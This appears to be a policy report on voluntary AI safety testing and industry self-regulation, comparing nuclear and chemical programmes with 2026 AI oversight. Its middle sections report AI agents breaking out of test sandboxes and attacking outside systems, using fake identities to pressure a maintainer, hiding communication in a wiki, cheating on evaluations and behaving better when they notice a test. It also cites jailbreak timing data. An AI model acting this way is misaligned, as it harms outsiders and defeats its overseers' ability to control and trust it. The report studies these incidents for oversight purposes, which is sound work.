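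The codes may explain this. They prescribed management practices but not emissions levels, so a plant could pass an audit and still pollute as much as before. An audit of an AI company against its own weak framework would have the same limitation.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with other companies, it is unclear how much Responsible Care contributed to that cut.

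### The 33/50 programme on toxic emissions

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and they did not have to set numerical targets of their own. The EPA offered certificates and good publicity. According to the agency, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

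Some of that fall would have happened anyway. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act forced companies to reduce several of the same pollutants. Researchers have long disagreed about how much the programme added to the reduction.

In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the voluntary programme. Only some of the plants had made their own commitments. Emissions fell, but the decline was not associated with a plant's own commitment. The study could have missed part of the programme's effect, because a parent company that joined might have cleaned up all its plants, including those that had made no commitment. Bi and Madhu Khanna also used plant-level data and found that participating plants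 cut their releases significantly faster, although the effect was weaker in some of their tests.

The prospect of less scrutiny from regulators may have motivated companies more than publicity did. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence that companies joined partly for this reason, and that regulators did scrutinise them less. The EPA could offer this reward only because it had the power to inspect and fine them. The US institute has no such power, so it cannot offer an AI company lighter enforcement in return for good behaviour.

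In the magazine Resources (2007), Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer compared 33/50 with voluntary energy and climate programmes in Europe, Japan and the United States. They estimated the effects of the energy programmes at no more than 10%, and typically nearer 5%. The estimated effect of 33/50 was much larger, though they acknowledged that newer research had cast doubt on it. Stronger incentives mainly increased the number of companies taking part and had less effect on how much each one did. They thought voluntary programmes were worthwhile where a law would take years or lacked support, but hard to defend where the public wanted "major changes in behavior".

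### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of self-regulation most often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear companies created it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and they pay for it. INPO sends experienced inspectors, including staff from other companies' plants, to examine how each plant operates. It grades the plant and keeps the report confidential.

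A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Running time is an imperfect measure of safety, and the companies also earned more when their reactors ran longer. Still, such a large improvement is rare among voluntary programmes, and most accounts give INPO some of the credit.

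INPO's authority took time to develop. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which a review by senior executives gave it more power. If a plant performs badly, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of leadership or a shutdown. The nuclear companies had good reason to accept this, because after Three Mile Island they knew that an accident at one plant could ruin all of them.

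Financial incentives added to the pressure. A plant's INPO rating affects what it pays for insurance. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance at all. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that makes reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident, so each company has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others operate.

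Finally, INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They cited Joseph Rees, a scholar who studied both industries and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

People disagree about how much the regulator mattered. The industry figures Claims Journal interviewed gave more credit to the involvement of chief executives and to blunt private criticism than to federal authority. Devanney thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the NRC's. The regulator could still be necessary even if both claims are true, because INPO has never operated without one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its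 co-chairman, Bill Reilly, expected any such body to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

### What AI developers have in common with nuclear operators

The table compares the programmes on the features that seem to have made INPO different. The Responsible Care column describes the programme before certification began in 2005.

| | Responsible Care | 33/50 | INPO | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
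|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None required | None under the programme | Regular visits by experts | Government testing, if the company allows it |
| Peer pressure | Private meetings | Little | Strong, up to board level | Mostly through industry groups |
| Money at stake | Reputation | Publicity and lighter scrutiny | Insurance and shared accident costs | Reputation, customers and some fines |
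| Regulator in the background | Yes, but not for the codes | Yes, the EPA | Yes, with power to close a plant | In the EU and some US states, but not for US releases as a whole |

AI developers do have one important advantage, which is that very few companies build frontier models. There are fewer of them than the 27 members INPO had at the time of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. In a group that small, everyone notices when a company has not published a framework or has released a model without testing it, and the chief executives can meet in one room.

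AI companies also share a reputation to some extent. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident halted nuclear development. But AI companies compete for the same customers, and a scandal at one could send business to the others. Nuclear companies faced much less competition because governments regulated the electricity market. A plant manager wouldn't lose sales by teaching a colleague at another company how to avoid an accident.

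Competition also makes peer inspection difficult, because engineers from one AI company who examined a competitor's unreleased model would learn some of its most valuable secrets. Government testers can replace them, and the UK institute's staff probably have the skills, but they need the company's permission each time. Antitrust rules are another obstacle. King and Lenox pointed out that these rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its own members, and they could also restrict an agreement among AI developers to delay a competitor's model.

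Measurement is also harder for AI. Chemical plants had to report their releases in pounds, and anyone can check how often a reactor runs, but there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic gave this uncertainty as a reason for dropping its promise, and an industry body would face the same problem in deciding whether a member had fallen short.

Insurance could do more than it does now, but no law makes AI companies pay for each other's accidents, as reactor owners must. OpenAI therefore lacks the kind of financial stake in Anthropic's safeguards that one reactor owner has in another's. Insurers would also struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

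Of the conditions that help voluntary promises hold, the threat of regulation is the most open to change. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, in February, it partly blamed the lack of federal action, and the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has had that power since August 2026, and bills before Congress would let the US government block a release. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, has studied several industries and concluded that effective self-regulation uses pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. He also found that the better programmes often had a third party check compliance. AI companies have more reason to fear regulation now than in February, but outside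 checks still depend largely on their consent.

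## Does testing without legal power change what is released?

A company that receives a bad test result can fix the flaw, strengthen its safeguards, postpone the launch or drop the model. There is good evidence that testing by the US and UK institutes has led to fixes and stronger safeguards, but very little that it has postponed or stopped a release.

### What OpenAI fixed in 2025

The best-documented fix concerns ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI released it in July 2025, and the US institute found two new security flaws in it. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The institute's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work they produced an attack that succeeded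 about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

That was a quick repair of a serious problem, but it came after the release. According to OpenAI, the institute used its early access to learn how the system worked and attacked it only after it was public. Customers were probably using a product with both flaws until the repair.

The UK institute's work came closer to changing a release, because it continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, mostly in the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers. It also corrected settings that had let harmful material through without triggering moderation. By the end of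 the most intensive period, the testers set off so many warnings while developing a universal jailbreak that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker. OpenAI reported that the UK institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before.

Most of this detail comes from OpenAI, which published its account on 12 September 2025 and had an interest in making the collaboration look good. The US agency NIST confirmed the main point two weeks later in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). It credited the US institute's research with concrete security improvements at both companies, but referred readers to the companies' own posts for the specifics. There is therefore good evidence for the fixes, but it is unclear how many of the reported weaknesses OpenAI left open.

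OpenAI might have found some of the flaws without government help. It described more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, some of it with outside partners. The UK institute still found more than a dozen weaknesses, which suggests that its specialists, with their unusual access, added something.

### How long it takes to defeat the safeguards

If testing improves safeguards, testers should need longer to defeat them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expected a beginner to need far longer.

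The comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Progress on other models and subjects was much slower, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

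It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the institute. UK AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much effort and money each developer had put into its defences. Models' scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack, so developers have to choose to invest in safeguards. An institute's findings could encourage them to do so, but so could customers, competitors and the companies' own testers. UK AISI did not name the two models, so outsiders cannot check whether it helped to strengthen the second one.

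The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested. A law requiring models to resist every universal jailbreak would have kept all of these systems off the market, at least in the form tested. To allow any releases, a legislature would have to decide how many hours a model must withstand attempts to jailbreak it, and for which kinds of request.

The seven-hour figure is probably out of date. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a February 2026 post announcing an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the attacker's work, hours of expert effort become a less useful measure of safety.

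In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI acknowledged that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Few outsiders could therefore have traced its influence before then. Some of these results may have led to changes that neither the institute nor the companies announced.

### No published case of a stopped release

When NIST announced the US institute's new agreements in May 2026, it did not mention any release that the institute's tests had stopped or delayed. OpenAI's account of its work with both institutes describes fixes but no delayed launch.

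Some of the models the US institute had evaluated were still unreleased in May, and NIST did not say why. A company may hold back a model because it is unfinished, too expensive to run or meant only for internal use. It could also delay a launch after a private warning and never disclose the reason. Testing may therefore have delayed some models, but supporters of voluntary testing have no published case to cite.

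The timing of testing affects which changes are realistic. Correcting a faulty setting can take a day, but retraining a model that behaves badly may take weeks. If testers get access shortly before launch, as often happens, the company can make small repairs much more easily than it can reconsider the model. If they get access after launch, or not at all, as with Mythos 5.1, testing can influence only later versions.

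An institute without legal power can still publish an unwelcome result. In September 2026, the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. Customers can use the finding to ask OpenAI for better controls or to choose another model.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a security test. OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during tests by Irregular, a firm that checks models' cyber abilities for developers. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them, and the exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this in August and added that Irregular had reported related incidents involving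 other developers.

Anthropic found similar problems in its own records when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had mistakenly connected these tests to the internet. The search missed a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that turned up in August while Anthropic was assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

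The UK institute, by contrast, had deliberately connected its models to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code.

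The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It also accepted part of the blame, since it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, and mistakes in some instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not detect it until 28 July. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of detection.

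On 21 July the institute had already published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating in an evaluation is much less serious than attacking strangers, but the finding was a reason to expect that models would not always complete tasks in the intended way.

These events complicate the case for both sides. The UK institute did the job governments gave it by discovering dangerous behaviour that it had never seen so clearly outside a simulation, but its test also put outsiders at risk. A law requiring tests of every frontier model would lead to more such exercises, so it would need to set safety standards for testers as well as developers. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

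### Who disclosed the incidents, and when

| Incident | When someone noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | July, from Hugging Face and then OpenAI |
| Claude models enter outside systems in three cases | During a search of old transcripts | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Agents act against real people in the UK institute's test | 28 July | 4 August, from the institute and OpenAI |
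| OpenAI model breaks into a website during Irregular's test | By 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Fourth Claude case, from January | August | 9 September, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents use an old wiki to communicate | Apparently months before September | Early September |

Most of the disclosures were fairly quick. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the UK institute for publishing a thorough 35-page technical report within a week of discovering the problem. The institute took six days to tell OpenAI about its model's part in the incident, and OpenAI made this public a day later.

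California's 15-day deadline would not have sped up either of the August disclosures. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have required OpenAI to report the Irregular incident by 1 August, three days before it did so voluntarily. This assumes a broader definition of a reportable incident than the states have adopted, since theirs apparently left out the Hugging Face attack. The report would have gone to officials, and not necessarily to the public.

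The wiki case is a better argument for a legal duty to report. In May, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately edited an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about this many months before it became public. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, described it as one of many cases whose details surfaced only in September. If Moody is right, a clear duty to report could have alerted officials, before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents were evading their restrictions.

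A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have made little difference in the January case, because Anthropic could not report an incident it had not noticed. A duty to examine the records of every cyber test might have revealed the incident months earlier. Anthropic eventually found it because it had agreed to give transcripts to an outside evaluator, which counts in favour of voluntary review.

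Congress also had to rely on what companies and evaluators chose to share. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incidents at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He told senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The incidents did change the companies' behavior. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve safety. This goes further than any of the 2025 fixes because it affects models not yet released. But it followed a series of public embarrassments, only one of which came from an institute's test, and the companies can speed up again whenever they like.

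### The UK institute's October investigation

On 23 October the UK institute and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the British test in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

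The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Those findings make it harder for any developer to treat the July incident as Anthropic's problem alone.

A company that receives a bad result can argue that the model thought it was in a simulation and would have behaved better in real life. Järviniemi and colleagues advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because a model's stated reasons may be wrong. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Another developer could interpret the same evidence more generously and release its model.

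Newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulations, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the models could behave worse in ordinary use than in an evaluation, and a good result would be falsely reassuring. A regulator that based a licence on such a test would have the same problem.

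### Models in use before an outside test

Testing before a public release can come too late if the company already uses the model internally. In mid-July 2026, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model, Model 2, which the company considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Before its release, an internal model can already write code, run experiments and, as the Hugging Face attack showed, harm outsiders.

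Outside evaluators have begun to look at how AI companies use their own models internally. The UK institute has tested the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 pilot study of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies chose to take part, including Meta, which was not among the five companies with US evaluation agreements.

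Anthropic now publishes risk reports that also cover unreleased models. In one section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

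They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, the next model could be more dangerous even if Anthropic's safeguards work as well as before.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have removed passages or prevented publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

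METR had much more access for its second review, published on 5 November, which covered the risk that AI would speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

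Outside review can at least correct a company's reasoning. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of an earlier report, from February 2026, in line with METR's updated review. But the revision would change only a document, about three months after its date, and METR had no authority to require it.

Cotra doubts that outsiders can yet "verify" or "audit" such assessments in the usual sense. Companies do not make standardised claims about these risks that a reviewer could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A regulator with the power to block a release would face the same difficulty, but it could demand the evidence without giving the company a veto over what the regulator published.

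## How voluntary is the US testing programme in 2026?

No American company has to give the federal government a model to test, and the main executive order on the subject rules out a compulsory licence. But ten days after President Trump signed that order, his administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut them off for every customer to comply. The programme is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to refuse a test has to guess whether the government would use other powers to hurt it.

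### The draft that Trump postponed

Before May 2026, some administration officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that decides which medicines Americans can buy. But according to Tech Policy Press, the draft order that followed in May described the testing as voluntary and expressly barred a licensing requirement, as did the final order.

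Trump pulled the draft anyway. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, that he postponed the White House ceremony because he thought the policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed the final version less than two weeks later.

The draft was already voluntary, so Trump can't have objected that it legally forced companies to submit their models. He may have thought that companies would find a government invitation hard to refuse, or that a month of testing would become the normal wait before a release. Either worry implies that testing can delay a company that has the right to refuse it.

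### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June treats advanced AI mainly as a cybersecurity problem. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST, and the order does not mention the US institute, which already had evaluation agreements with five companies.

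The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early. A bank or power company could then use the model to find and fix its own security flaws before criminals had a similar model.

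In the text that the White House published, the 30-day period of government access comes before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which can be well before the public gets it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* instead summarised it as access for 30 days before deployment. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 22 March, the government's access could begin on 30 January, 51 days before the public release.

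Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer a weekend and stay within the order's terms. The full thirty days would be long enough for the several weeks of testing that the UK institute reserves for the most worrying models.

The ban on licensing is narrow. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so officials cannot cite that section as their authority for one. But another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for longer than 30 days or let its details leak, the company would have to sue under another law.

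In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House defends this design as working "hand-in-hand" with industry, in contrast to what it calls President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The two administrations differ less on testing than this suggests, because Biden's officials also relied on voluntary agreements to get access to models, although his Commerce Department did propose compulsory quarterly reports.

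The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" it builds, including the NSA's classified benchmarks and a review window before release. This is a good reason to take the order seriously, because setting up the tests, secure facilities and relationships with developers is most of the work of creating a compulsory system. Once they exist, Congress could make the tests mandatory with a fairly short law.

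### A framework without a public text

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way. By then, AI agents had broken into the systems of several real companies, so the government had more reason to want the tests than it had in June.

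The White House did not publish the framework. Classifying the tests makes sense, but it is much harder to see why the procedure should be secret. A document explaining how a developer applies, who sees the model and how long officials can keep it would reveal nothing about how to carry out a cyberattack.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the framework is. Outsiders can't check whether the government asks companies for more than the order describes, or whether a company that declines loses anything. The British government, by contrast, has published some of its memoranda with AI companies. They are vague, but readers can see that they are not legally binding.

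### The accord of 29 September

The next step came partly from the industry. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about a pledge at a White House state dinner for the Chinese president in late September. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had been talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to him. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and administration officials helped shape the text.

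On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

Under the accord, each company will set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It will also give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems. An independent outside auditor will assess whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board will review the auditor's reports. The accord includes no promise to let the government test models, so it adds private checks without expanding the government's programme.

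Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in their Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the signers were already doing parts of this or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told them that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents.

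Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. The accord's text leaves room for one, suggesting that it may make sense to write the steps into law over time.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the deadlines that evening. The table matches them to the four parts of the accord, based on the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

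| Commitment in the September accord | What each company agreed to in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Staff with authority to oversee models | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
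| Independent outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee to review the auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord, and the most likely consequence is embarrassment if somebody notices. Reporters can ask each company for the name of its auditor on 1 January. They will find it much harder to tell whether an internal team is new or an existing one with a new name.

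A company could also meet every deadline without changing much. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They are due to start a month before the companies must have minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. They could help write the standards, but they would later be checking their own work. The board committees have the same problem, because their first meeting and the standards are due on the same day.

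By the December meeting, the companies and the government had also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting.

The deadlines are still better than a promise with no dates. If the auditors begin work in early 2027, they will be about a year ahead of the compulsory audits in Illinois. But the list of December commitments includes none of the Illinois law's rules on the auditors' independence, their access to documents or the publication of their findings.

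State law could still make some of the promises enforceable if a company copied them into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53.

### Who stayed out

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. At least these two companies, then, could decline the president's invitation to sign.

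The accord and the evaluation agreements also cover different sets of companies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have joined both. Microsoft has an evaluation agreement with the US institute but did not sign the accord. Neither Meta, which led the drafting of the accord, nor Nvidia was among the five companies with announced evaluation agreements in May. Amazon was in neither group. A company can therefore choose the form of scrutiny that suits it, and Meta chose the accord, which lets it hire its own examiner.

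### What stands behind the invitation

Government contracts could put pressure on companies to accept testing. The US institute helps with federal AI purchasing, so a company that refuses testing could find it harder to sell to the government. But neither the June order nor the accord's four commitments make contracts depend on testing. This pressure is mostly hypothetical so far, though it may become important later.

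The companies also want other things from the administration. On the day he signed the accord, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company that needs federal support for billions of dollars of construction has a reason to keep the president happy, even if nobody threatens it.

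Export controls are a much stronger form of pressure, because the government has already used them. On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

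News reports have sometimes described this kind of measure as a licence requirement, since export controls usually work that way, but Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) described a directive that suspended access outright. The difference matters to a company because under a licence requirement it could at least apply for a licence.

An unnamed senior administration official explained the controls by saying that Anthropic had responded recklessly to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 and had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On that account, the government was reacting to the company's attitude as well as to the model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026,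 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

Anthropic's customers therefore lost the models for about 19 days. The company in the earlier example, whose new model brings in $1 billion a year, would lose about $52 million in that time. That is 52 times California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53, and well above the $19 million that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed for one violation lasting 19 days. Anthropic's actual loss is likely to differ, but a government that can do this can frighten a developer without a safety statute.

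The episode does not show that the government uses export controls to make companies accept tests, because Anthropic had been under an evaluation agreement with the US institute since 2024 and the agreement did not protect it. The lesson for other developers may be to respond quickly when officials complain about a model, whether or not they have agreed to testing.

The threat of legislation was weak when the companies signed the accord. Trump opposed a federal law, Congress was at an impasse, and Johnson told reporters that agreement on a law was "elusive". The threat is stronger now. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on the day the companies accepted their deadlines. The first deadlines fall just before the new Congress meets and the rest within its first month.

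A company with an auditor and a board committee will be able to tell the new Congress that a strict law is unnecessary, or that a law should just copy the accord. That gives companies a reason to meet the deadlines even though nobody will fine them for being late. But Trump can still veto a bill, so companies may see little danger in falling behind.

### Whether informal pressure helps

Supporters of voluntary testing could welcome this. The history of the chemical and nuclear industries suggests that companies keep their promises better when they fear something worse, and export controls are worse for them than voluntary testing. Export controls also let the government act on a dangerous model immediately, while Congress debates a law. Anthropic and the government settled their dispute in less than three weeks, which is faster than most lawsuits or rulemakings.

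The less favourable interpretation is that companies now bear the burdens of regulation without its protections. A regulator normally publishes its rules, applies them to every company in the same position and allows appeals. In June the administration targeted two models from one company, and an anonymous official gave the reason to the press. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the controls as unprecedented. A competitor with a similar flaw in its model could not have known whether it would face the same controls.

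This matters for safety as well as fairness. In the example of two developers, A and B, a penalty of more than 1 for skipping testing makes both of them test.

But suppose officials punish companies for reasons unrelated to testing, such as a personal quarrel, and this lowers A's expected payoff by 2 whether or not it tests. If B tests, A gets 1 by testing (3 − 2) and 2 by skipping (4 − 2). If B skips, A gets −2 by testing (0 − 2) and −1 by skipping (1 − 2). Skipping is still better by 1 in both cases, so the risk of punishment gives A no reason to test.

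Unequal treatment causes a different problem. If A expects a penalty of 2 for skipping and B expects none, A tests and B skips. A then gets 0 and B gets 4. The company that tests loses out to its competitor, just as it would under a law that could not be applied to a foreign rival.

Informal pressure therefore improves safety only if companies believe that testing and fixing their models will protect them from it, and that their competitors face the same pressure. The June episode is mixed evidence on whether they are protected. The official blamed Anthropic's response to security concerns, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review. But Anthropic was already one of the companies most willing to let the government test its models, so other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperation offers little protection.

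The pressure could also make testing less useful. The US institute can't punish companies, which is supposed to make them more open with it. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Anthropic. A company that finds a serious flaw may hesitate to tell the institute if it thinks the information could reach the officials who decide on export controls. The same applies to the NSA's classified tests, because finding that a model is very good at cyberattacks would be an obvious reason to restrict its export.

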